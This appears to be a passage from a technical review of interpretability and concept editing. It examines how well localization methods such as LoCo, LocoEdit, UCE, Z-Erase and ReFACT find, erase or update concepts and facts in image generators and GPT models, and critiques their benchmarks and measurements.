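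In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for concepts by layer, scale and grid position. Their method, LoCo, uses nearly the same attention score as Zarei and colleagues but keeps a separate value for each position instead of averaging. It then selects the top 5% of all layer, scale and position combinations and gives those a neutral prompt. The test set has 1,467 concepts in ten categories.

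The follow-up experiment includes the controls that the PixArt comparison lacks. These are the average CLIP similarities for Infinity over 500 prompts:

| Positions given neutral text | Match with the concept | Match with the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The top positions clearly matter more than others, but the random row is puzzling. The neutral prompt describes the same background, so random swaps should not change it, yet they damaged it much more than the targeted swaps did.

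The located positions also hold information besides the concept. When Jiang, Liu and colleagues used the swap to suppress nudity, detections over 4,703 risky prompts fell from 211 to 55, but FID on everyday captions rose from 29.3 to 52.4, a large loss of quality.

The researchers claim that 94.7% of the concept signal passes through the first two scales. It makes sense for a concept to enter early in this design, because once the coarse grid contains a Batman-like figure, later scales will tend to fill in Batman even from a neutral prompt. But the 94.7% is hard to interpret. It can't be the share of selected positions, since the two coarsest grids contain far fewer positions than the 5% that LoCo selects. And when the researchers fine-tuned only selected scales, 159 of the 211 nudity detections remained, compared with 96 when they fine-tuned only selected layers. Choosing the right scales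 should have worked better if nearly all of the signal entered at two of them.

The selected positions are stable for a given concept, overlapping by 89.6% across random seeds and 83.7% across prompts (shared positions divided by all positions in either set). Positions for different concepts overlap by only 4.4%, slightly above the 2.6% expected from two random selections of this size. If concepts enter mainly at the coarsest scales, they must use different layers there, because those grids have few positions to divide among concepts. This would differ from SANA, where most concepts use the same blocks.

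Jiang, Liu and colleagues report similar swap results for HunyuanImage-3.0, which they also treat as a coarse-to-fine autoregressive model. However, *Z-Erase*, which has the same first author, classifies HunyuanImage-3.0 as a single-stream diffusion transformer. A diffusion model has time steps rather than coarse-to-fine scales, so the Infinity results are safer to rely on.

### Choices the prompt leaves open

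Attention scores and prompt swaps can only trace concepts that the prompt mentions. For attributes it doesn't mention, the probes that Zaleska and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggested that self-attention holds the information. A direct comparison supports this. Steering after cross-attention lowered their measure of gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.365, while steering after self-attention in the same blocks lowered it to 0.085.

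They then tried two transformers, SANA and FLUX. In SANA, they selected the six of 20 self-attention layers whose activations best predicted gender. (Zarei and colleagues count only ten blocks in SANA, so the two groups may have used different versions.) Steering these six layers changed the person's gender and, in the examples shown, disturbed the background less than steering all 20. In FLUX, steering ten layers toward "woman" raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, and steering them toward "man" raised the share of men from 39% to 95%.

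Experiments on FLUX can't confirm the finding about self-attention, however, because the model's joint attention combines the functions of self-attention and cross-attention. Zaleska and colleagues steered the image part of each block's output in FLUX. Their result shows that a few blocks are enough to control gender, but not which kind of attention normally determines it.

When the prompt names a gender, the text can determine the gender of the person in the image. In one SANA example, the main prompt asked for a doctor writing notes, but a single cross-attention layer received "a photo of a woman" instead, and the doctor changed from a man to a woman. The same attribute can therefore come from the text through cross-attention or from the partly generated image through self-attention, and a search that uses only one kind of intervention will find only one of these routes.

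Steering can also work in layers other than those with the best probes. Zaleska and colleagues tested this in Stable Diffusion XL, a U-Net, by steering "a photo of the USA president" toward Barack Obama. Steering the 20 best of 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 83% of pictures, compared with 51% for 20 random layers and 91% for all 70. Steering all 70 also changed the rest of the picture most.

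### Tracing features instead of layers

A block handles many concepts at once, so finding the right block leaves much unexplained. Mazur and colleagues study smaller units in FLUX.1 [schnell], a version that needs only four denoising steps. For each MLP, they train a transcoder, a much wider network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input while keeping most of its own units inactive. These units, called features, often respond to something recognizable, such as the word "cat" or red areas of a picture.

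To find out what activates a feature, Mazur and colleagues freeze the attention weights and normalization factors of one run. The path from earlier features to the chosen one is then linear, so its input is an exact sum of contributions. An earlier feature contributes

$$A = z\,(g \odot \gamma)^\top d,$$

where $z$ is how active the feature is, $d$ is the vector it writes into its stream, and $\gamma$ is the scaling that the block applies to its MLP output. The gradient $g$ gives the chosen feature's sensitivity to changes at that point. Input vectors and the transcoders' errors make up most of the remaining sum. Repeating this for the strongest contributors produces a graph that runs back toward the prompt and the noise.

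In graphs for 20 image features, text-stream sources supplied 89.9% of the contributions at the first of four steps and 5.4% at the last. Some of this drop is inevitable because the picture starts as pure noise, but an intervention confirmed that timing matters. Reversing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while reversing them during the last two never removed it. Graphs of a related model, FLUX.1 [dev], showed the same shift. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, text still supplied about a third of the contributions at the end.

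The graphs also split concepts into parts that a ranking of blocks would miss. For "a baseball bat on a table", Mazur and colleagues found five features that respond to the words "baseball bat" and five others that respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove". They reversed each group on a set of 16 prompts, with three seeds each, and people judged the pictures without knowing the condition:

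| Features reversed | Shape kept, identity lost | Object replaced or gone |
|---|---|---|
| Words for the object | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Related words | 87.5% | 6.3% |

In a typical result, the bat became a ball in the first case and a plain wooden stick in the second. All ten features are in the text stream of blocks 5 to 11, which suggests that FLUX's image network continues to resolve word meanings after the text encoder has finished. A U-Net like Stable Diffusion 1's never updates its token vectors, so the text encoder has to resolve those meanings beforehand.

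Another graph contained a text feature that fires on "dog" and suppresses cat features. Reversing this feature alone produced no cats in 36 pictures from dog prompts. Reversing the dog features alone usually removed the dog but produced a cat only once. Reversing the text feature and the dog features together turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures, even though each reversal was weaker than in the separate tests.

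In these interventions, Mazur and colleagues multiplied the features' activity by numbers between −15 and −80, far outside the normal range, rather than simply switching the features off. The results show that the features can control the picture, but are weaker evidence of how much they contribute in an ordinary run.

Mazur and colleagues used colors to test whether the graph is better than simpler rules for choosing features. Prompts such as "a white stop sign" often produce a red one anyway. The researchers reversed an image feature for red together with three text features, and varied how they chose the three. Features chosen from the graph gave the requested color in 82.1% of pictures, compared with 76.7% for features that tend to be active at the same time as the red one, but this difference was not statistically significant. Features from the graph destroyed the object less often,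 in 13.8% of pictures compared with 21.7%.

The graphs also cover only part of the model. They include the MLPs of the first 16 blocks but leave out how the model computes its attention weights. Earlier features account for only 46% of the input to image features, and errors account for another 30%. Mazur and colleagues looked through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs to find their case studies, so the examples show what tracing can uncover but not what a typical concept looks like.

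### Editing a model with shared matrices

These findings are harder to apply to single-stream models because each layer uses the same matrices to process both the text and the picture. When Jiang, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned these shared matrices in Z-Image Turbo to erase a concept, the model's pictures turned into noise, whichever layers they chose.

Z-Erase gets around this by applying the change to text tokens only. With $H_{\text{img}}$ and $H_{\text{txt}}$ for the image and text vectors, and $W$ for a query, key or value matrix, the layer computes

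$$H'_{\text{img}} = H_{\text{img}}W, \qquad H'_{\text{txt}} = H_{\text{txt}}(W + \Delta W).$$

Applying $\Delta W$ only to text tokens in effect gives the text its own matrices again, as in FLUX's double-stream blocks. But the model then has to keep track of which tokens are text and store $\Delta W$ separately, since it can't be folded into $W$. Because $\Delta W$ is separate, anyone who has the weights could presumably delete it.

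Jiang, Fan and colleagues find $\Delta W$ by training. One part of the objective pushes the model's prediction away from the concept, another reduces attention to the concept's tokens, and a third penalizes changes to predictions for unrelated prompts. The weight on this penalty rises when those predictions drift faster than a set tolerance and falls when they are stable.

An earlier, simpler attempt set all attention to the concept's token to zero. This kept the concept out of the image, but misspellings such as "Applee" and "Eiffle" brought it back, because blocking attention to a word doesn't remove the model's ability to draw what it refers to.

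The trained version reduced the number of nudity detections over 4,703 risky prompts from 649 to 161 and barely changed the CLIP score on everyday captions (31.47 before, 31.25 after). UCE, adapted to the same model, did about as well on nudity but lowered that score to 21.66. Z-Erase was less effective on faces. After it erased 50 celebrities, a CLIP classifier's accuracy on them fell only from 33.9% to 23.5%, while accuracy on 50 celebrities it was supposed to keep fell from 32.2% to 28.3%.

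## Does knowing where a concept sits make the edit better?

In GPT models, tracing a fact barely helps in choosing which layer to edit. The evidence from image generators is mixed. One text-encoder edit works only in the layer that tracing identified, while other edits succeed at many depths or in every cross-attention layer at once. Few of these experiments compare the chosen layers with random ones, so it is hard to tell how much localization helped.

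### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL as support for their tracing results, but they compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing results for each fact individually. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they ran a trace through the model's 28 MLP layers, then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time, at nine depths.

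ROME and its successor MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but the location of the strongest trace varied a great deal between facts, and for many it was in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Hase and colleagues expressed the trace as a fraction of the total effect, and the edit's success as a fraction of the largest possible gain. With $o'$ for the false answer and $\hat{P}$ for probabilities after the edit,

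$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{*,\,h}[o] - P_*[o]}{P[o] - P_*[o]}, \qquad \text{rewrite score} = \frac{\hat{P}[o'] - P[o']}{1 - P[o']}.$$

Here $h$ stands for the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers, at the token where restoring them helps most.

Facts with a strong trace at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there, though they should have been the easiest if a fact's location mattered. The correlation between trace strength and editing success was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most others. In a regression, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in ROME's rewrite score, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8%.

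That result looks so extreme partly because ROME works so well. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably lies between the last layer and the rest. That left little for the trace to explain. Paraphrases are a better test, because the choice of layer accounts for only 27.9% of the variance in how well ROME's edits carry over to them. Adding the trace raised that slightly, to 30.3%.

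Writing in a false answer is also a different task from recovering a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four tasks that come closer to tracing. The table shows how much of the variance in the rewrite score the regressions explained, for ROME and for fine-tuning five neighboring layers:

| Task | ROME: layer alone | ROME: layer and trace | Fine-tuning: layer alone | Fine-tuning: layer and trace |
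|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Insert the answer that the noisy prompt gave | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Erase the true answer | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Strengthen the true answer | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Force the true answer from a noisy prompt | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The largest gain, 3.2 percentage points, came from the last task, which most closely resembles tracing. Even on that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. For erasing a fact, the closest equivalent to concept erasure in image models, tracing added at most 0.3 points with any of the four editing methods.

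The result also held for 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. It held again when Hase and colleagues instead located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero and measuring how much the right answer's probability fell.

A ROME edit in one layer may outweigh information that builds up over five or ten other layers, so an editor can change a fact in layers that do not hold it. Tracing would then show where information travels during a run, but not necessarily where an edit will take effect. Tracing did help in choosing which token to edit. It pointed to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

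Work from 2026 suggests that the answer also depends on the wording and the model. *KnowledgeDebugger* reports that rephrasing a fact shifts the traced layers, which suggests that tracing doesn't find a fixed storage site. In masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, tracing and edit success correlated at 0.98 in one model and only 0.33 in another.

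### One layer out of twelve

The clearest evidence for localization in an image generator comes from DiffQuickFix. Basu and colleagues applied the edit to each of the twelve self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, for styles, objects and facts. They then computed the CLIP score between the new pictures and the original attribute, such as "van gogh", where a low score means the edit worked. The score fell only after edits to the first layer, which causal tracing had identified. After edits to any other layer, the pictures looked much like those from the unedited model.

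This is a better test than most because the formula and the shape of the edited matrix are the same in every layer. Its result differs from the GPT-J result, where ROME worked in almost every layer. One likely reason is that DiffQuickFix, like tracing, swaps one ordinary layer output for another, which would explain why they succeed and fail in the same layers. ROME and ReFACT instead search for a value strong enough to override the other layers.

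The trace predicted where one kind of edit would work, but it may not have been necessary. A DiffQuickFix edit takes less than a second, so an editor could try all twelve layers and compare the images. Tracing also identified the same layer for every attribute, so this experiment cannot show whether it would help with concepts located in different layers.

### A few cross-attention layers or all of them

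TIME and UCE edit every cross-attention layer without locating anything first, and both can work well, so localization is not necessary for a successful edit. It could still make the edit cleaner, and LocoEdit is an attempt at this.

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* compares LocoEdit in its chosen window of layers with the same kind of edit in all layers. For some prompts about objects and facts, the local edit gave the right picture and the all-layer edit gave the wrong one. This favors the local edit, but the comparison has only example pictures, without scores, and leaves out styles.

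The all-layer failures probably come from side effects, because if every layer treated "Snoopy" exactly as it treats "dog" and nothing else changed, the model would draw a dog. Each edited matrix also shifts the output for other words that overlap with "Snoopy", and editing 16 layers does this 16 times. Editing any small set of layers would reduce that damage, so to show that the chosen window matters, the comparison would also need to include an edit of the same number of layers elsewhere in the model.

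The choice of window should matter for LocoEdit because its edit is close to a permanent version of the prompt swap used to pick the window. The swap should therefore predict the edit's success much better than a trace predicts ROME's. The main difference is that the swap replaces the vectors of all tokens, while the edit is written for one token. This difference fits what happened in DeepFloyd, where the swap found layers that control a style but editing those layers failed.

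The swap also gives a rough upper limit on what a local edit can achieve. Human raters in the LocoGen study scored each change from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete change). They gave a 4 or 5 to 86.7% of the swaps for facts and 62.2% for objects, but only 37.5% for styles. Two or three layers were evidently enough to weaken a style but often not to remove it. However, widening the style window beyond two layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 hardly lowered the CLIP score, which is why Basu, Rezaei and colleagues stopped at two.

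In Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit did about as well as DiffQuickFix on styles, better on facts and slightly worse on objects. LocoEdit also harmed results on ordinary prompts slightly less. After a style edit, the average CLIP score on those prompts fell by 0.05 with LocoEdit and by 0.43 with DiffQuickFix. The two methods edit different networks but remove the same concepts about equally well, so neither location can be the only place where an edit works.

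### Training only the located part

Researchers can also test localization by fine-tuning only the chosen part of a model and comparing the result with the same training on the whole model. Zarei and colleagues did this with PixArt-α, using the 30 artists whose styles it reproduces best. They trained the model to treat each artist as it treats a generic anchor such as "a painting". They trained all 28 blocks in one version and only the five with the highest attention scores for that artist in the other.

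After 200 training steps, the two versions had erased the styles about equally well. The local version did less harm to other artists' styles and to general image quality, trained 15% to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory. In a similar experiment, the model learned a new subject, such as a particular dog, from a few photographs. Training only nine blocks worked better than training all of them on every measure, including how well the pictures matched the prompt.

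Editing any five blocks would probably give some of this advantage, since fewer changes to a model are less likely to cause unwanted effects. It is more interesting that editing the five chosen blocks erased Van Gogh's style as completely as editing all 28. But this comparison can't show whether the attention scores helped. They did if editing five random blocks would remove the style less completely.

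LoCo, the method for Infinity, comes with a more detailed breakdown. Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version to stop producing nudity, and varied how narrowly they restricted the training. Lower numbers are better in the first two columns of results, and the CLIP score should stay high:

| Part trained | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
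| None | 211 | 29.3 | 31.4 | – |
| Whole model | 82 | 30.1 | 31.0 | 35 |
| Located layers | 96 | 33.2 | 28.2 | 10 |
| Located scales | 159 | 48.2 | 26.9 | 12 |
| Located layers and scales | 87 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 8 |
| Top 1% of positions | 118 | 29.4 | 31.4 | 3 |
| Top 5% of positions | 75 | 29.9 | 31.1 | 6 |
| Top 10% of positions | 59 | 32.1 | 29.9 | 10 |

The model trained only in the located layers produced more nudity than the fully trained one and drew everyday scenes less well. Localization helped only when it also specified grid positions. With the top 5%, the locally trained model did slightly better than the fully trained one on all three measures and took about a sixth of the time. The advantage was larger for violence, where detections fell from 1,282 to 306 with local training and to 384 with full training.

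The 10% row complicates this because training on a tenth of the positions removed more nudity than training on all of them, so full training is unlikely to have reached its limit. With more steps or a higher learning rate, the fully trained model might have removed more, at some cost in quality. The comparison used only one setting of each method, so it doesn't show whether this would happen.

In LoCo, Jiang, Liu and colleagues restrict which positions supply the training signal, but the resulting change applies at every position of the grid because a layer uses the same weights throughout. The method may work because the signal comes from places where the concept is present, which would be like choosing better training examples. Training with a random 5% of positions would help test this. The group did test random positions in its prompt swaps, where the located positions affected the concept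 far more.

### LocoEdit against UCE on newer models

Kumar and colleagues made the widest comparison of a local closed-form edit, LocoEdit, with one that covers every layer, UCE, by testing both on four recent models. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, assigned each picture to one of 10 styles or 20 objects. The removal score is the share of pictures in which LLaVA no longer recognizes the removed concept. For objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE scored 84% and LocoEdit 38%. On the smaller Infinity model, LocoEdit did better, with 86% to UCE's 72%.

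These scores need a baseline, because LLaVA sometimes fails to recognize a concept in pictures from the unedited model too. Subtracting its accuracy on those pictures from 100% gives the first column of figures:

| Model | Removed | Missed before any edit | Missed after LocoEdit | Missed after UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Styles | 37.9% | 41.5% | 61.8% |
| FLUX | Styles | 68.2% | 66.5% | 67.4% |
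| Infinity-2B | Styles | 61.2% | 81.3% | 68.6% |
| Infinity-8B | Styles | 36.8% | 80.1% | 76.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Objects | 5.7% | 37.9% | 84.5% |
| FLUX | Objects | 4.7% | 35.8% | 87.5% |
| Infinity-2B | Objects | 4.4% | 85.7% | 72.5% |
| Infinity-8B | Objects | 3.6% | 88.7% | 75.4% |

On FLUX, neither edit shows any sign of removing styles, because their scores of 66% and 67% are no higher than the 68% of unedited pictures in which LLaVA failed to detect the style. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, LocoEdit's 41.5% is less than four points above the baseline for unedited pictures. For objects, the baseline is so low that accounting for it changes little.

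Suppose $A$ is LLaVA's accuracy on the unedited model and $U$ the removal score, both as fractions. The share of recognizable pictures that the edit accounts for is then roughly

$$1 - \frac{1 - U}{A}.$$

For styles in Infinity-2B, this gives 52% for LocoEdit and 19% for UCE, a much wider gap than the raw scores suggest.

UCE does better on the two diffusion transformers wherever the effect is measurable, and LocoEdit removes more from both sizes of Infinity. UCE also removed more in a separate test on FLUX, reducing nudity detections from 605 in the unedited model to 173, compared with 335 for LocoEdit. However, it harmed quality more, raising FID from 21.3 to 30.7, compared with 26.7 for LocoEdit.

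The layers in Infinity and FLUX were located with different procedures, so we can't conclude that localization helps in Infinity and hurts in FLUX. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX change the text vectors from layer to layer, which rules out LocoGen's usual prompt swap. Kumar and colleagues instead set the keys and values of three neighboring attention layers to zero, generated pictures from 100 everyday captions, and measured how far the CLIP score fell. They chose layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and layers 1 to 3 in FLUX.

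This finds layers that matter for pictures in general, which may have no special connection to Van Gogh. The three layers were the same for every concept, so LocoEdit's poor results on the two models are weak evidence of how well it would work with layers chosen for the concept. Infinity keeps its text vectors fixed, so Kumar and colleagues could use the ordinary prompt swap on that model, and presumably did.

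The edit may also work less well because the text vectors change from layer to layer. An edit written for the text encoder's output should work best in the earliest layers, where the vectors have changed least, and UCE edits those layers along with all the others. That could explain UCE's lead in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where LocoEdit left the earliest layers unchanged. It does not explain the result in FLUX, where LocoEdit changed the first three layers.

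Even in Infinity, the two methods differ in more than the number of layers they edit. UCE has a list of concepts to preserve, which limits the edit, while LocoEdit has only a general penalty on changing the weights. A stronger edit in a few layers could remove more than a weaker one in all of them, regardless of which few layers are edited.

The side effects fit this explanation, at least in the smaller model. After style removal in Infinity-2B, LLaVA recognized the objects in 62% of pictures with LocoEdit and 74% with UCE, and LocoEdit also had the worse FID (91.6 against 77.6). In Infinity-8B, LocoEdit again did more harm to objects but had the better FID. When either method removed an object from either Infinity model, LLaVA's accuracy on the other objects dropped from about 96% to about 70%, so editing only a few layers did not protect them.

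Locating the layers also took time, 300 seconds for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 400 for FLUX, while UCE needed five seconds of preparation. Each edit then took half a second with either method.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use the same formula, targets, penalty and preservation list throughout, and vary only the layers. It would edit the located layers, several random sets of the same size, and all layers. It should also control for the size of the edit, since an all-layer edit changes many more weights. One way is to adjust $\lambda$ until each version removes the concept from the same share of pictures, then compare the damage to neighboring concepts. The unedited model's scores should be reported with the results, so that styles the model could not draw aren't counted as removed by the edit.

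Such a test would take little compute in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model has 16 cross-attention layers, so there are only 15 windows of two adjacent layers, and a closed-form edit takes about a second or less. Generating and scoring images would take up nearly all the compute. Researchers could run both the prompt swap and the edit in every window for many concepts, then repeat the regression from Hase and colleagues on the results.

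That regression would separate two kinds of knowledge that the current experiments mix together. One window may be best for nearly every style, in which case an editor can look it up once and never locate anything again, as ROME's users do with layer 6 of GPT-J. Localization would be worth repeating for each concept only if the best window varied between concepts and the swap could predict it. PixArt may be a better model for testing this than Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the number of blocks a style depends on varies so much between artists in PixArt. However, its T5 encoder spreads an artist's name over several tokens, so the test would probably have to use fine-tuning instead of a closed-form edit.

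## How is success measured, and is an erased concept gone?

Researchers usually test an erasure by giving the edited model a plain prompt, such as "a painting in the style of Van Gogh", and having another model check the picture for that style. This only shows whether the name still produces the style. After a closed-form edit, the model can often still paint in the style even when the name no longer produces it. The checking models also make errors, sometimes large enough to reverse the ranking of two methods.

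### CLIP as the judge

A CLIP score can fall because the whole picture has got worse, and it can stay fairly high after the concept has gone. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then measured the results with CLIP and with object and style classifiers. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, had the worst CLIP score (24.3, where lower is better), although the classifiers found the concept in only 0.6% of its pictures. UCE had a better CLIP score (22.4), but the classifiers still found the concept in 4.4% of its pictures. One likely reason is that gradient ascent tends to replace a concept with a close relative, which still gets a fairly high CLIP score.

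Researchers also use CLIP to score edits to text encoders that come from CLIP. Arad and colleagues scored ReFACT with a larger, separately trained CLIP model rather than the one they had edited. But ReFACT moves a prompt toward a new answer, such as "Joe Biden", in CLIP's space, and the test then checks in a similar space whether the picture is closer to that answer than to the old one.

Because a face that resembles neither person can pass this test, Gu and colleagues replaced it with a minimum score. For each test prompt, they had the unedited model draw the new answer 50 times and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the CLIP scores. A picture from the edited model succeeds if

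$$\text{CLIP}(\text{picture}, \text{new answer}) \ge \mu - 2\sigma.$$

They compared several thresholds against labels from Qwen-VL-Max, a model that recognizes celebrities. This threshold matched the labels best, and every threshold matched them better than the old test did. Human labels showed the same pattern.

The new threshold lowers ReFACT's scores so much that TIME overtakes it on TIMED, the dataset of attributes such as the color of roses:

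| Dataset | Model | Closer to the new answer than the old | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED | Unedited | 4.3% | 25.8% |
| TIMED | TIME | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| TIMED | ReFACT | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| RoAD | Unedited | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2% | 28.8% |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4% | 39.1% |

The threshold is too lenient for attributes, though. It passes a quarter of the unedited model's pictures on TIMED, presumably because an ordinary red rose already matches "a pack of blue roses" quite well. On related prompts, it passes half. Requiring a picture to meet both conditions would be safer than relying on either one.

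### A classifier that misses the style

UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of painting styles and objects, includes a classifier for each. The style classifier was trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. When Kumar and colleagues ran it on pictures from unedited versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and two sizes of Infinity, it recognized only 2.1% to 6.1% of the styles, although the object classifier was right more than 90% of the time. If the style classifier were used to measure style removal, these unedited models would score about 94% or higher.

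Kumar and colleagues switched to LLaVA and compared it with human raters. Two people looked at 100 pictures, ten for each of ten styles, and agreed that 89 showed the intended style. LLaVA recognized the style in 84 of those 89 (94.4%). It found no style in 68% of unedited FLUX pictures. Since LLaVA rarely misses a style that people can see, FLUX probably failed to produce one in most of those pictures.

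The check doesn't show how often LLaVA reports a style that isn't there, an error that would make a successful erasure look like a failure. The pictures also seem to have been easy, since LLaVA found the style in at least 84% of them, compared with 32% to 63% of unedited pictures in the main experiment.

### What else disappears

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, measured how erasing one concept affects its relatives in Stable Diffusion. They distinguished objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Monet and Pissarro), members of the same category (goldfish and guppy), and things that people mention together (lock and key). They used CLIP as a classifier, which picks the best label for a picture instead of scoring a single caption. The table shows how often it recognized each kind of concept:

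| Method | Erased objects | Look-alike objects | Similar artists | Paired things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

AdvUnlearn and Receler, which both use adversarial training, erased objects most thoroughly but did the most damage to the styles of similar artists. Scores for members of the same category also fell sharply, from 92.1% to 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and 36.7% with Receler. UCE did the least damage to related concepts but also erased the least.

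UCE does well on average but badly in some cases. After it erased "goat", CLIP recognized sheep in 37% of pictures, down from 99%, while recognition of bighorn sheep hardly changed. After it erased "cat", recognition of lynxes fell from 94% to 69%, yet kittens, which should have been erased too, still appeared in 73%. Such uneven results are plausible because two words' vectors can overlap more or less than their meanings do.

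Hot-air balloons and houses survived every method in the published results for erasing cats, goats and seals, which is reassuring but covers only two unrelated concepts. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested 79 everyday objects with added sizes, colors and materials, and found much more damage. Recognition of everything the edits should have preserved fell from about 92% to 67% with UCE and 53% with the worst of six methods. CLIP probably didn't cause the drop, because three question-answering models gave nearly the same figures. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because Saha and colleagues also erased combinations such as "red car", which share words with many prompts that should survive, such as "red bus".

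Attributes can also end up on the wrong object. In one example, a model edited to erase "couch" was asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, and it made the plant blue.

A classifier can recognize the right animal in a picture even if it is badly drawn. Amara and colleagues therefore used a model trained on human feedback to rate visible flaws, with higher scores for cleaner pictures. In the test that erased "cat", the score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, slightly below MACE (73.5) and AdvUnlearn (74.6). UCE looked the gentlest in the table above, but it did no better than those two methods on this measure. Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that should have survived UCE. They preferred the unedited model's pictures for quality and lack of distortion, but were closer to neutral on which picture matched its label better.

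### The concept or the route from its name

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues describe two ways an erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when the prompt names it but can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. A plain prompt can't distinguish the two. When the prompt named the erased concept, the classifiers detected it in at most 4.4% of pictures for all seven methods.

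A closed-form edit of cross-attention is avoidance almost by construction, because it redirects the concept's name but doesn't change the convolutional and self-attention layers that turn the result into an image. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also classify UCE as avoidance based on their tests, along with two versions of ESD. More generally, researchers have often found that erased concepts can be recovered.

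The pictures a model draws in place of an erased concept are another clue to whether the concept is gone. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues increased the strength of several erasures step by step and tracked how far the pictures moved from the original concept. With gradient ascent, the pictures moved steadily away and settled on one consistent substitute. With ESD, the movement leveled off and the pictures became varied, much like those a model draws without a prompt. The researchers acknowledge that this clue can be misleading, because a model that is only avoiding the concept sometimes draws a consistent substitute too. UCE could easily produce one, since its user chooses the replacement.

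Methods that came closer to truly removing a concept did more damage to unrelated ones. The classifiers recognized unrelated concepts in 75.0% of pictures after UCE, but in only 52.2% after gradient ascent and 52.8% after STEREO, both of which left few traces of the erased concept. Some methods don't fit neatly into one category, since STEREO and MACE looked like removal in some tests and avoidance in others.

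It is also unclear how much an erasure should remove. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove the related style of Edvard Munch. The expected answer is clearer for categories, where erasing the category should also remove its members, but current methods fall short of this. Across six categories, Saha and colleagues found that members of an erased category, such as cars after "vehicle" was erased, still appeared in more than 80% of cases. Such an edit fails if the goal was to remove vehicles, though it may have succeeded if the goal was only to stop the word "vehicle" from working.

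### Does the model know who the president is?

When an edit updates a fact, such as who is president, it is similarly unclear whether the model has learned the new fact or only to produce a different face for one phrase.

ReFACT's generality score of 86.8% on RoAD doesn't settle this, because RoAD contains few real paraphrases. In the published example about the Prince of Wales, four of the five related prompts repeat the title and add a scene, such as "in a carriage". Only "Heir apparent to the British throne" rephrases it. Arad and colleagues also tried "A president" and "The president" after making Joe Biden president of the United States. These prompts mostly gave the same pictures as before, which is reasonable because they could refer to any president. But a few pictures that had shown Donald Trump now showed a president who was neither Trump nor Biden, so in those cases the edit had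 weakened the old association without supplying the new one.

Gu and colleagues built the CAKE dataset, which directly tests paraphrases and prompts that mention two edited roles. Its 100 entries use invented facts, such as Tim Cook being president. The table uses their stricter threshold. EMCID spreads an edit over several layers, while MPE leaves the image generator unchanged and uses GPT-3.5 to rewrite outdated prompts.

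| Prompt | ReFACT | EMCID | MPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited phrase | 33.7% | 82.6% | 94.4% |
| The same phrase in a scene | 42.5% | 48.5% | 88.8% |
| A paraphrase in a scene | 34.1% | 39.4% | 63.1% |
| Two edited roles together | 35.7% | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| Related things that should not change | 31.2% | 20.0% | 71.2% |

Paraphrasing accounts for only part of the failures. EMCID fell 34 percentage points when a scene was added and another nine when the role was also reworded. ReFACT failed on most prompts even with the original wording.

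The last row is more revealing. After an edit to "the president of the United States", CAKE also tests "flag of the United States" and "currency of the United States". The unedited model passes 96.9% of such tests. These prompts also end in "States", the token at which ReFACT makes its edit, so it's not surprising that the edit affects them too. ReFACT scored 95.4% on RoAD for leaving neighbors unchanged, but RoAD's neighbors in the Prince of Wales example are other people, such as "Prince Harry", whose names end differently.

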